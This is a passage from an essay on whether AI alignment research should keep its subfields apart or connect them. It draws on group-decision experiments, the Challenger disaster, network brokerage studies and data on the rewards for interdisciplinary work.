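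In practice, it may be hard to recognise the match. Comparing two findings is easy, but if each of the four specialties has produced 50 findings, there are 15,000 possible pairs from different specialties. At an hour per pair, one person working full-time would need about eight years to compare them all. Most pairs would be unrelated, so defenders of specialisation can fairly ask how anyone would know which ones to compare.

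### Groups that fail to pool what they know

Putting people in a room together does not solve the problem either. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. There were 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral.

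In some groups, every member received all the facts. In others, the members had all the facts between them, but each saw only two of A's eight good points and all four of A's bad ones. In one version, each member also saw all of B's good points and only one of the bad ones. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because the best option looks poor to each person but good to anyone who combines what they all know. Stasser and Titus warned all the students that other members might have information they lacked.

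Of the 18 groups whose members had all the facts, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with a hidden profile. In the version that favoured B, discussion made matters worse, raising the share of students who preferred B from 61% to 75%.

Stasser and Titus offer a simple explanation, which is that a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact. A fact that only one person knows then comes up 30% of the time, while one that all four know comes up

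1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. In every hidden-profile group that chose A, at least two members had preferred A from the start.

Later experiments support the same conclusion. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to a summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. Larger groups typically talked for longer but spent more of the discussion on what everybody already knew. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, cites the same meta-analysis as finding that groups discussed far more common than unique information.

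These experiments were mostly short meetings of people with no expertise and little at stake. Stasser and Titus's students also had to recall the facts from memory, whereas researchers can consult each other's papers. Specialists might do better, since they expect their colleagues to know different things. But the experiments also leave out some difficulties of real research, since all the students spoke the same technical language, belonged to the same group and had been told that facts might be missing.

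Disagreement seems to help under some conditions. In one version of Stasser and Titus's experiment, half of each group received information favouring B and the other half information favouring C, but these groups did no better. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports a larger test, in which 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the right candidate. Groups whose members began with different preferences did better, even when none of them had initially preferred the right candidate.

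*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) turned the experiments into a benchmark of 65 tasks after finding that teams of language models also consistently failed on hidden profiles. An AI company that splits its safety research among many agents can't assume that the agents will combine their findings better than people do.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

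In the 1980s, the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, who lose circulation in their fingers and toes when they are cold. Nobody had suggested this in print. Swanson combined findings from 34 articles that described changes in the blood that might relieve the condition and 25 articles that reported similar changes from fish oil in the diet. No citations or other bibliographic clues connected the two sets of articles.

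*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a clinical trial of the idea at Albany Medical College. Doctors randomly gave 32 patients either 12 capsules of fish oil a day or an olive oil placebo, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was getting which. Fish oil improved patients' tolerance of cold and delayed the spasms in their blood vessels, but only in those whose condition was not caused by another disease.

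Swanson took the trial's early results as evidence that unconnected literatures can yield new knowledge. That seems right, although the trial was small and tested only one connection. It is less clear how much time the connection saved. The Albany doctors presented their results in April 1988, two years after Swanson published the full medical argument, so they may have had the idea independently.

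Swanson's method also suggests an answer to the problem of the 15,000 pairs. He connected two sets of articles through the changes in the blood that both mentioned, so he did not need to compare every article with every other. Alignment researchers could also look for shared terms, such as a model, test or training run that appears in both a security report and an interpretability paper. Such a search works only on findings that people have written down and released, so it would miss much of the work in security and governance, as well as the remark in a researcher's notebook about a signal of unknown meaning.

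### NASA before the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the joint's rubber seals failed in the cold. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). NASA's booster managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

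The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She coined the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure can keep people from knowing what their colleagues know, even if nobody is hiding anything. Before each flight, engineers' assessments passed through several levels of review and lost detail at each one. Senior officials had neither the time nor the expertise to reconstruct it. NASA's safety staff relied on the booster engineers for much of their information, so they were poorly placed to question it. The officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know about the previous evening's argument. OpenAI had a smaller failure of this kind in 2026, when the leaders of its July response did not know about the agents' message board.

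Structure was only part of Vaughan's explanation. She also described a "normalization of deviance", in which the specialists who knew the seals best saw damage on earlier flights and gradually came to accept it. Even if information had flowed perfectly in those years, senior managers would have received the specialists' reassurance along with the data. During the last-minute discussion, the two organisations did exchange information, but some people who shared the engineers' worry kept quiet because they thought it was someone else's place to speak.

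Some of the missing evidence did not require contact between specialties at all. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found seal damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 1 in 300

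In the discussion before the launch, people compared only the flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern. Their organisations also had records of the undamaged flights. More careful analysis within the specialty could have revealed the danger, so the accident supports the case for depth within specialties as well as exchange between them.

### When each side is right

Keeping research groups separate helps when they are taking independent routes to the same answer, the evidence is thin and there is time to wait. When each group has a different part of the answer, it helps for them to share what they know. Alignment research has both kinds of problem, sometimes in the same case.

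The decision whether a model is safe to release can benefit from independent routes. Suppose evaluators and interpretability researchers each miss 20% of dangerous models, and their errors are unrelated. They will both miss only 4%. If the interpretability researchers see the evaluators' verdict first and simply adopt it half the time, the share that both miss rises to

0.20 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 12%

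It would be easy to triple the error rate this way without anyone noticing, because the two teams would agree more often and their joint verdict would look more reliable.

Specialists need to share findings across subfields to detect behaviour that someone has planted in a model. Security staff may know that somebody tampered with the training data, while an interpretability researcher has found a signal in the model that responds to an odd phrase. Neither fact is very alarming alone, and keeping the two groups apart would only prevent anyone from connecting the two facts.

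To reconcile these needs, each team could record its own verdict before seeing anyone else's, and then share that verdict and its raw findings. Working separately at first would keep teams from copying each other's mistakes. It would also preserve differences of opinion, which helped the groups in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment. Some researchers could continue with the less popular method, as Rosenstock and colleagues recommend, while still seeing everyone's results. Security researchers would still have to withhold details of unfixed vulnerabilities, though they could often tell a few trusted people in the other specialties.

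Nobody knows in advance whether one method can reveal a hidden danger or whether the danger comes in two pieces, so a community has to decide how many people should compare findings instead of doing specialist work. If two of the ten researchers in the example switch to comparing findings, the chance of finding a danger that one method can reveal falls from 96.9% to 93.8%, while the chance of finding one that comes in two pieces rises from zero to 88%. The community will therefore find more dangers on average by making the switch if more than about 3% of dangers come in two pieces.

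That threshold assumes that the people comparing findings recognise every match. If they recognise only one match in ten, the move is worthwhile only when more than about 26% of dangers come in two pieces. The loss would also be greater in a specialty that needs a critical mass of researchers. The case for assigning people to connect the subfields depends heavily on how often they notice something that specialists would have missed.

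## What do people who connect separate groups discover?

In the example of the ten researchers, moving two of them from specialist work to comparing findings helped only if they recognised enough of the matches. Sociologists have studied people in similar positions, mostly in companies, and some have found that these people have better ideas than their colleagues. But good ideas are not necessarily warnings about risks, and people who see connections between separate groups often do little to bring those groups together.

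### Structural holes

People who work together tend to think alike. They hear the same news, learn the same methods and dismiss the same objections, so after a while they have little new to tell each other. A structural hole is a missing link between two such groups, and a broker is someone with contacts in both. *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (Burt, 2004) describes brokers' creativity as an import-export business. An idea that is ordinary in one group can be valuable in another, so a broker can benefit from passing it on without being a genius.

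Burt lists four things a broker can do, roughly from easiest to hardest. The broker can tell each group about the other's interests and difficulties, bring a practice that works in one group to the other, notice an analogy between groups that seem to have nothing in common, or combine elements from both into something new. The joint experiment in the password example was the fourth kind, but it began with the first, when one person mentioned an unexplained signal to another.

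Burt's measure of how closed a person's network is, called constraint, is

c = Σ_j (p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj)²

Here p_ij is the share of person i's contact that goes directly to person j. The inner sum adds the contact that reaches j indirectly, through each mutual acquaintance q. The score is high when most of a person's contact leads back to the same few people, and low for a broker.

Suppose an interpretability researcher divides her time equally among an evaluator, a security engineer and a policy adviser. If those three do not know each other, there is no indirect contact:

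c = 3 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.33

If they all know each other and also divide their time equally, each receives a third of the researcher's contact directly and a ninth through each of the other two:

c = 3 × (1/3 + 2/9)² ≈ 0.93

The intermediate case is also instructive. If the researcher introduces only the evaluator and the security engineer to each other, each of them now splits their time between two people:

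c = 2 × (1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2)² + (1/3)² ≈ 0.61

One introduction nearly doubles the score. If brokers profit from low constraint, they have a reason not to introduce their contacts to each other.

The measure records who talks to whom, not what they know. The researcher would also score 0.33 if she talked to three evaluators who worked at different companies and had never met, although they might all tell her the same thing.

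### Ideas in an electronics company

Burt tested the theory on 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company in 2001. The company had many gaps between groups to bridge. Among 89 of the most senior people, only 15 of 514 links directly joined two different business units.

An online survey asked the managers what one thing they would change to improve the supply chain, and whom they talked to about their work. It produced 455 ideas. Two senior managers rated the ideas' potential value from one to five, without knowing whose they were. One left some ideas unrated, explaining that they were "too local in nature, incomprehensible, vague, or too whiny". The table shows the results, with constraint multiplied by 100.

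| Constraint | Average rating | Share of ideas dismissed by both judges |
|---|---|---|
| 11–45 | 2.4 | 14% |
| 46–71 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 72–100 | 1.5 | 43% |

One highly rated idea came from a manager with a score of 38, who wanted supply-chain staff involved while engineers were still drafting a proposal. Engineers often named the only supplier they had ever dealt with, and by the time the supply-chain staff saw the contract, it was too late to find a cheaper one. A manager with a score of 72 wanted everyone to keep following the agreed processes after their training, and both judges gave that idea the lowest mark. In alignment research, a fairly close equivalent of the first idea is to bring in security staff while evaluators are still designing a test.

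The company also rewarded brokers. In Burt's model, a manager with a very open network (a score of 10) had a 68% chance of a promotion or an above-average raise in the following year, compared with 28% for a manager with a completely closed network. Among senior managers and executives, brokers also earned more than others of the same rank, age and education.

The connection between brokerage and good ideas was clear but weak. Constraint, rank, age, education and several other factors together accounted for only 15% of the variation in the ratings, so many brokers must have had poor ideas. The judges may also have favoured brokers unintentionally. Both ran large business units and cared about coordination between units, a topic that managers with contacts in several units would be likely to write about. Burt doubts that this explains the result but accepts that only an experiment could settle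 the question.

The brokers had seen beyond their own units, but the units stayed disconnected and most of the good ideas were not acted on. Ten months later, Burt showed a list of 100 top ideas to the new head of supply-chain operations, who knew of only 16 managers who had tried to win support for their ideas. Managers usually discussed their ideas with the people they already talked to most, and 31% had not discussed them with anyone.

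For safety, the follow-up may matter more than the ratings. In the ten-researcher example, two people who compared findings full time had an 88% chance of seeing a danger that came in two pieces. If they pressed the matter only as often as Burt's managers did, the chance that anybody else heard of it would be

0.88 × 0.16 ≈ 14%

People whose job is to compare findings would presumably follow up more often than managers who answered a survey. But a company that creates such a job should also decide who has to listen to them.

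### Inventors and scientists

Brokers' ideas also seem to spread poorly among inventors. Fleming, Mingo and Chen (2007), in *Collaborative brokerage, generative creativity, and creative success*, examined patents from 1975 to 2002 by 35,400 inventors who worked with others. They found that having collaborators who did not work with each other could help an inventor produce new ideas, but others were then less likely to use them.

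A likely reason is that everyone in a close group understands what the group has made, so any member can explain, defend and recommend it. When a broker combines the work of three people who have never met, only the broker understands the whole. An invention can wait ten years for someone to adopt it, but a warning about a model that is already being sold is needed much sooner.

Brokerage depends on what collaborators know as well as whether they have met, but constraint does not measure what they know. Mori and Sakaguchi (2018), in *Collaborative Knowledge Creation*, found in Japanese patent data that inventions were more novel and more often cited when the inventors' collaborators had knowledge that differed from their own.

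Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, studied how 17.9 million papers combined earlier work. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they checked whether scientists cited the two together more or less often than in a randomised citation network. They counted a paper as highly conventional if its typical pair was more familiar than that of the median paper, and as containing something unusual if at least about a tenth of its pairs were rarer than chance would produce. The table shows the share of papers in each group that became hits, meaning they were among the 5% most cited after eight years.

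| | Nothing unusual | Something unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Less conventional | 2.05% | 5.33% |
| Highly conventional | 5.82% | 9.11% |

The most successful papers were therefore mostly familiar, with a few surprising combinations. About 50% of papers by teams of three or more contained something unusual, compared with 36% of papers by single authors, and the team papers were otherwise just as conventional.

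One explanation is that readers need something familiar to compare a strange claim with before they can judge it. Uzzi and colleagues note that Newton developed his laws of gravitation with his new calculus but presented them in accepted geometry. Similarly, an interpretability researcher who wants evaluators to act on an odd signal inside a model might do best to write an ordinary evaluation report, with pass rates and controls, and add the signal as the only unfamiliar element.

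Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, asked who produces surprising research. They trained a model on earlier biomedical papers, physics papers and patents to predict which topics and journals people would combine next, and called a combination surprising if the model had given it a low probability. They then compared three possible sources of surprise: a researcher who has worked in an unusual mix of fields, a team with an unusual mix of people, and an "expedition", in which researchers take a method from their own field and publish in a distant one.

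Expeditions were the best predictor of success, ahead of unusual careers and mixed teams. Biomedical papers with the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as average to be among the 10% most cited in their year. Swanson's work on fish oil and Raynaud's disease would count as an expedition. This result gives some support to defenders of specialisation, since researchers need a speciality before they can take it into another field.

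However, Shi and Evans could study only papers that journals had accepted, and journals may be harder on outsiders. Suppose insiders and outsiders each submit 100 papers, of which 10 are excellent. Editors accept all the excellent papers, 80 of the insiders' other papers and only 20 of the outsiders' others. The share of published papers that are excellent is then

insiders: 10 / 90 ≈ 11%

outsiders: 10 / 30 ≈ 33%

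The outsiders appear three times as good, although the two groups did equally good work. Shi and Evans expect that reviewers' scepticism contributes to their result, and they call for experiments to test whether expeditions cause advances. Among patents, where examiners do not protect a discipline from outsiders, expeditions were not significantly linked to success.

Other evidence on mixing fields is less consistent. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* supports combining distant fields, but mentions an earlier study in which interdisciplinary programmes in Dutch physics had less impact than programmes at the core of the subject. The newcomers to interpretability brought fresh insights but repeated mistakes that specialists had already corrected.

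### Would brokers notice dangers?

Ratings and citations measure whether an audience welcomes an idea, and audiences seldom welcome a warning. On the evening before the Challenger launch, NASA's booster managers would have given the engineers' warning a low rating, so a study that relied on such managers' ratings would have counted the most important idea as a failure. Brokers might be good at noticing hazards and still score badly, or they might score well because they have learned what senior people like to hear.

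The findings vary even for ordinary creativity. Perry-Smith and Mannucci, in a paper on social networks and creativity, call the evidence for structural holes "equivocal" because several studies found no connection. *Not All Brokers Are Alike* reports that more brokerage goes with more creativity only up to a point. However, Chen, in *Social Brokerage, Psychology, and Innovation in Intra-organizational Networks*, cites a 2015 meta-analysis that placed brokerage among the features of a person's network that matter most for innovation. Brokers probably do have an advantage on average, but it is too unreliable to predict what any one broker will contribute.

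It is also unclear how much of brokers' advantage comes from their position in the network. Able people may attract contacts in many groups, and they would have good ideas in any position. Burt could partly check this because 114 of the managers had grades from the company's leadership programme. Brokers got better grades, but when Burt used both grade and network position to predict the value of a manager's idea, only position helped predict it. However, a grade on a four-point scale is a crude measure of ability, and it might miss curiosity, which could lead a person both to meet people in other groups and to think of improvements.

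A company can avoid some of this problem by choosing who moves. Burt describes how Hewlett-Packard routinely moved engineers between projects, a practice one engineer called "a paradise for creativity". An AI company could pick evaluators at random to spend three months with its security team, then compare their later reports with those of evaluators who stayed put. It would then learn whether the position itself helps.

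What helps a broker may not help everyone else. The constraint formula shows how quickly a broker's position weakens once the people on either side meet. Burt notes that brokerage has also helped people succeed in fraud and organised crime, where the profit depends on keeping others uninformed. Confidentiality is a more ordinary problem in AI. A firm that tests models for several companies may see the same fault at two of them, and its contracts may forbid it from telling either about the other. Irregular was in a similar position in 2026, when its test with the unlucky company name affected several customers. People who link separate parts of the AI safety network may also hold information they are not free to share.

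A survey like Burt's could directly test how well brokers spot hazards. Researchers would ask several hundred people in the four specialties to name the most likely problem that no team is dealing with, and to say whom they talk to about their work. Experts would rate the answers without knowing who gave them, and a year later the researchers would check which of the problems had occurred. They would also need to count false alarms, because someone who predicts every possible disaster will be right about some.

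### Can AI make the connections?

A language model trains on text from nearly every field, more than a human broker could read in a lifetime. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI systems will therefore widen the range of hypotheses scientists explore, because they can generate and check many candidates that people relying on intuition have to skip. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also regards breadth as the main strength of language models, since they can combine distant literatures and translate between disciplines' vocabularies. It says their main weakness is that their output can sound plausible without being true.

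The largest test so far had discouraging results. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 research ideas from five language models in five different set-ups, across 12 fields of science. Each time, the model received five related papers and was asked to propose something new. In four of the set-ups, it could also search for more papers. They then measured how far apart the ideas and papers were in meaning.

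The AI ideas were 7.5% closer to each other than human papers from the same research areas were. They were also closer to their starting point, at an average distance of 0.32, compared with 0.41 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five starting papers. Only 10.5% of the AI ideas included a research question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% included a new method. Rarely raising new questions would be a drawback in a broker, because people who connect two safety specialties often need to ask a question that neither group has asked.

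The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI. A human author may cite a paper for a single statistic and write about something else, but the AI had to start from all five papers. Four of the five models were small, and by late 2026 none of the five was among the best available. But a stronger model alone may not solve the problem. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the five, was the only one whose ideas resembled human papers with normal citation rates, but its ideas were also the most similar to one another.

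More importantly, Tang and Yang gave papers from one research area to the AI and did not ask it to connect two areas. Gu and Krenn (2026) did ask an AI to do this in *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*. Their system, SciMuse, used GPT-4 to propose joint projects for pairs of research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society, based on both leaders' recent papers. In 2024, 110 of the leaders rated how interesting 4,451 of these proposals were, from one to five. About 25% received a four or five, and 37% received a one.

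In a smaller comparison, seven doctoral students wrote proposals from the same kind of material, with ten minutes for each and no internet. Six physics group leaders gave a four or a five to 29% of the students' proposals, 25% of GPT-4's and 33% of those from the newer GPT-5.2. The differences were not statistically significant. AI can apparently suggest collaborations about as well as a doctoral student who has ten minutes, and it can produce thousands of suggestions a day.

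The ratings were lower when the two researchers' fields were further apart. The AI may have made weaker connections between distant fields, or people may prefer ideas close to their own work. Gu and Krenn's design cannot separate these explanations, but the first has some independent support. *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons in which AI ideas borrowed from other disciplines more often than human ideas did, but often superficially. When researchers improved AI ideas by trying them out, the ideas became more practical but moved back towards small refinements within one field.

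AI may be more useful for sorting possible connections than for inventing them. Gu and Krenn trained a small network on the leaders' ratings to pick out promising proposals. About half of its top five earned a four or a five, twice the usual rate. A similar filter could help with the 15,000 pairs of findings from the four specialties, which would take one person eight years to compare. Suppose that 15 of the pairs matter, and that a model flags 90% of those but also 2% of the rest. The number of flagged pairs would be

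0.90 × 15 + 0.02 × 14,985 ≈ 313

A person who spent an hour on each flagged pair could check them all in about eight weeks and would find 13 or 14 of the 15 connections. The filter would be well worth having even though more than 95% of the pairs it flagged would be false alarms.

Other copies of the same model are a poor choice for that checking. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model and reading the same sources share biases, so they may agree on a mistake instead of correcting it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that one part of a system propose ideas freely while independent parts look for earlier work, derive predictions and reject any idea that no experiment could test.

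Such a filter also needs access to the findings. A company could run one over its own records, such as the separate warnings that OpenAI's staff did not connect before the Hugging Face break-in. Running one across companies would be harder, because they would first have to agree to share their incident reports. Attackers would also have a strong reason to steal a collection of every company's unfixed weaknesses.

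## Are researchers rewarded for connecting subfields?

At the electronics company Burt studied, managers who connected separate groups were more likely to win promotions and raises. Researchers depend more on grants, publications and citations. Across science, people who combine distant fields tend to win fewer grants per application, publish slightly less, and are often recognized late. Some eventually do well, especially if they establish themselves in one field first. Nobody appears to have measured these rewards in alignment research, where fellowships and jobs are mostly divided by specialty.

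### Grants

*Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) examined all 18,476 proposals sent to an Australian funding programme between 2010 and 2014, including the rejected ones, which most studies of grants leave out. Applicants had to say what percentage of their project belonged to each of 1,238 research fields. The paper used these percentages to score how interdisciplinary each project was, with a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species in a habitat. A project in one field scores 0, and one that draws equally on very different fields scores close to 1.

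Their fitted equation is

chance of funding = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × score))

which gives 20.5% for a score of 0 and 14.7% for a score of 1. A researcher at the specialised extreme would therefore write about five proposals for each grant, and one at the other extreme about seven. The pattern held in nearly every field, and the number of collaborators and type of university did not explain it.

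The data do not establish why interdisciplinary proposals are funded less often. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, suspects that the problem lies with reviewers, because a specialist may be unable to judge a plan for combining several disciplines. Bromham and colleagues also allow that the proposals themselves may be less focused.

British records seem to contradict the Australian ones. *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* (Sun, Livan and colleagues, 2021) studied 44,419 grants from seven research councils, each of which covers its own group of disciplines. It matched 709 researchers who had won money from at least two councils with 709 who had won it from only one and had a similar record up to 2010. From 2011 to 2018, the researchers with more than one funder won more grants, and larger ones.

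Both results can be true. Sun and colleagues had no records of rejected proposals, so their interdisciplinary researchers may have applied more often and also failed more often. At the Australian rates, someone at the interdisciplinary extreme would need to write 1.4 times as many proposals as a specialist to win the same number of grants. The British comparison also favours people who had already succeeded, because a researcher who applied to a second council and failed would count as a specialist.

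### Papers and citations

Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, a draft of an article that appeared in 2017, followed 854 scientists at American research centres and their roughly 32,000 articles. They scored each article by the fields of the works it cited:

score = 1 − Σ_ij s_ij p_i p_j

Here p_i is the share of the cited works in field i, and s_ij is the similarity of fields i and j, from 0 to 1. An article that cites two fields equally scores 0.5 if they are unrelated, but only 0.05 if their similarity is 0.9.

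In Leahey and colleagues' sample, a scientist at the 80th percentile for interdisciplinarity published 24 articles and received 297 citations, while one at the 20th percentile published 26 articles and received 253 citations. These figures leave out the citations lost by publishing fewer articles. Once the researchers included that loss, the overall effect of interdisciplinarity on citations was slightly negative. Interdisciplinary scientists also had more hits and more flops.

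Peer review did not seem to be the main obstacle. In the two journals that Leahey and colleagues checked, interdisciplinary articles took no longer to review than others. The delay came earlier, while researchers learned unfamiliar material and planned the work with unfamiliar colleagues. After the study was published, Leahey (2017) gave the same explanation in *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*. The loss of productivity was smaller when the same co-authors worked together again. Scientists who wrote separate papers in several fields published more than others, so the difficulty lay in combining distant ideas in a single paper, which work on a cross-cutting risk usually requires.

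Recognition can also be slow. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) analysed 661,643 articles from 2001. They called an article novel if its references included a pair of journals that no article since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. Only 11% of articles had such a pair. They compared the most novel 1% in each subject with articles that had no new pairs.

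After 15 years, the highly novel articles had 57% higher odds than ordinary articles of being among the 1% most cited in their subject, although their odds were lower in the first two years. They had 95% higher odds of being among the articles most cited by other fields, but no advantage in their own field, where they were at a disadvantage for the first seven years. They also appeared in less prominent journals than comparable articles.

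One example is a 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann, who put a slicing blade inside an electron microscope to image brain tissue one layer at a time. The method became important for mapping the connections between neurons, but the paper was not among the most cited 1% of biology papers until 2012.

Novelty is still a poor bet for an individual researcher. Raising the odds of a hit by 57% takes a 1% chance to about 1.6%, so more than 98 in 100 highly novel articles are not hits. They are also more likely than other articles to be among the least cited. A field that produces hundreds of highly novel articles can expect a few hits, but a researcher whose contract is up for renewal in a year or two will probably have only disappointing early citation counts to show.

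### The cost of learning a second field

The economist Benjamin Jones argues that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything new, which he calls the burden of knowledge. He found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors made their noted innovations rose by six years during the twentieth century, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011). They started later and did not make up for it by being more productive after early middle age. If mastering one specialty takes longer, fewer people will have time to master a second.

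Changing fields can put researchers at a disadvantage even at the start of their careers. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 applications for doctoral study at one American university. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to enter a different field from that of their last degree. An applicant making an average change of field was 0.8 percentage points less likely to be admitted than a similar applicant who stayed in the same field, against an overall admission rate of 15%. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale had about the same effect. Once enrolled, students who had changed fields graduated more slowly and had no advantage in publications or citations.

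These disadvantages are modest, but they recur later. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers who changed direction faced a penalty at every career stage and in every kind of funding it examined. *Slow Convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024) studied 154,021 people with biomedical doctorates. According to Ohio State University's summary, *Young scientists face career hurdles in interdisciplinary research*, the young scientists who did the most interdisciplinary work met career obstacles that their specialised peers did not.

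### Why the studies disagree

Some researchers have found that interdisciplinary work does not harm careers, or even helps them. Millar, cited in *Navigating interdisciplinary coastal research in the UK*, found that people with interdisciplinary doctorates were more successful at getting academic posts and published more. But in *Dissertators with Distantly Related Foci Face Divergent Near-Term Outcomes*, Kniffin, Hanks and colleagues (2020) found that interdisciplinary graduates earned less in their first year after graduating. Interdisciplinary projects may offer many temporary posts while departments fill permanent ones along traditional lines, so graduates could find work easily and still earn less.

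Career stage probably explains more of the disagreement. In *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, a large increase in a researcher's specialisation (one standard deviation) went with 25.7% more citations per paper, but the reward shrank with experience. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive scientists switched topics less than average in their first 12 years and more than average after that. Success may give scientists the freedom to switch, so a young researcher who switched as often as a successful senior one might not get the same results.

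The type of connection also matters. University of Michigan researchers found that papers did better in peer review if they drew on knowledge from several fields, but not if only their topic spanned several fields (Hindi, 2025, *Study: Does interdisciplinarity pay off?*). This fits the finding by Uzzi and colleagues that the most successful papers were mostly conventional, with a few surprising combinations.

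Kniffin and colleagues also found that people in low-paying fields earned more if they added a distant field, while people in high-paying fields earned the most by staying narrow. If the same holds in AI, a policy researcher might earn more by learning some machine learning, but a machine-learning engineer would have little financial reason to learn policy.

### How alignment research sorts people

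Many people now enter the field through fellowships, where they spend a few months on a project under an experienced researcher. MATS, for example, groups its mentors into tracks such as interpretability, evaluations, governance and security. Fellows have little time to learn a second specialty, and they finish with a paper and a reference in only one. AI companies then hire for specific teams, such as interpretability or security.

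Funders divide the work less consistently. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research in 21 areas. Some areas were problems, such as models that pretend to accept their training, and others were methods, such as analysing a model's internal activity. An evaluator and an interpretability researcher could apply together to work on one of the problems. A lawyer who wanted to work out what a company should do if its model pretended to accept its training would probably have needed to seek funding elsewhere.

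Whether researchers are rewarded for joint work also depends on where they can publish it. The evaluator and the interpretability researcher in the password example could send their joint experiment to a machine-learning conference, where a publication would help both their careers. A security engineer and a policy adviser who wrote about responsibility for a leaking sandbox would have more trouble getting the same benefit, because no single venue carries much weight in both their fields.

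In 2024, MATS described what safety organisations wanted from new technical staff, based on interviews with people in the field. It divided researchers into three types. "Connectors" turn theoretical ideas about AI risk into research that others can carry out, "iterators" run and improve experiments, and "amplifiers" know enough of the research to manage people and projects. Most organisations wanted iterators, and those growing fast particularly wanted amplifiers. Organisations hired few connectors, who were more likely to start their own line of research. Connectors in this sense link theory with experiment rather than one of the four specialties with another, so none of the three types covers somebody who compares security reports with interpretability findings.

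### The shortage of generalists

By 2026, discussion had shifted to a different shortage. In April, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support people entering the field, argued that its scarcest talent was "generalists", meaning programme managers, recruiters, founders, chiefs of staff and others who build and run organisations. Few of these jobs involve combining research findings, so the field could fill them all and still have nobody to compare the evaluator's failures with the researcher's signal.

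The table gives their estimates for research and for other work.

| | Research | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship programmes | about 20 | about 7 |
| Fellows expected in 2026 | 2,000–2,500 | about 300 |
| People already in such jobs | a few thousand | a few hundred |
| Qualified applicants per vacancy | often dozens | often 0–5 |

The number of fellows is weaker evidence of a shortage than it appears. Research programmes train seven or eight times as many people as the other programmes, but by the same estimates about ten times as many people work in research, so training is roughly in proportion to existing jobs. The number of qualified applicants is better evidence, though it comes from the two organisations' own experience and from anecdotes. The organisations also had an interest in finding a shortage, since they were launching a three-month residency for 15 to 30 generalists.

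The figures say more about competition among researchers. At the growth rates in the 2025 count of the field, technical and non-technical work together would add

600 × 0.21 + 500 × 0.30 ≈ 276 new posts a year

That would be one new post for every seven to nine research fellows. Competition is probably less severe than this ratio suggests, because the count misses many academics, departing staff free up posts, and some fellows attend several programmes in a row. But anyone facing such competition still has good reason to produce a quick, recognisable result in one specialty.

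A separate inquiry in 2026 drew on seven interviews and one written reply from people who run safety organisations. One participant, who matches candidates with employers, said about half of the roles were close to operations. The leader of a small research organisation said hiring for such roles was not among its main problems, because a personal recommendation had filled its last difficult vacancy. Most of the organisations relied on personal contacts, and some found it hard to judge experience from government, consulting or industry.

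If research teams also hire through contacts, people who want to change specialties face an extra obstacle, because most of their contacts will be in the specialty they are leaving. Several interviewees thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about the field in weeks. One reader doubted this and suspected that people who believe it have low standards.

### Is crossing easier here than in universities?

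There is a good case that alignment research favours work that connects subfields. A researcher can post a result on the Alignment Forum and get comments from several specialties within days, without waiting for an editor. Teams are small, and a start-up with ten employees cannot keep a separate department for each method. People also move often between companies, universities and institutes. Anthropic was able to move product engineers into security work in the spring of 2026, whereas a university would find it hard to move its chemists into another field.

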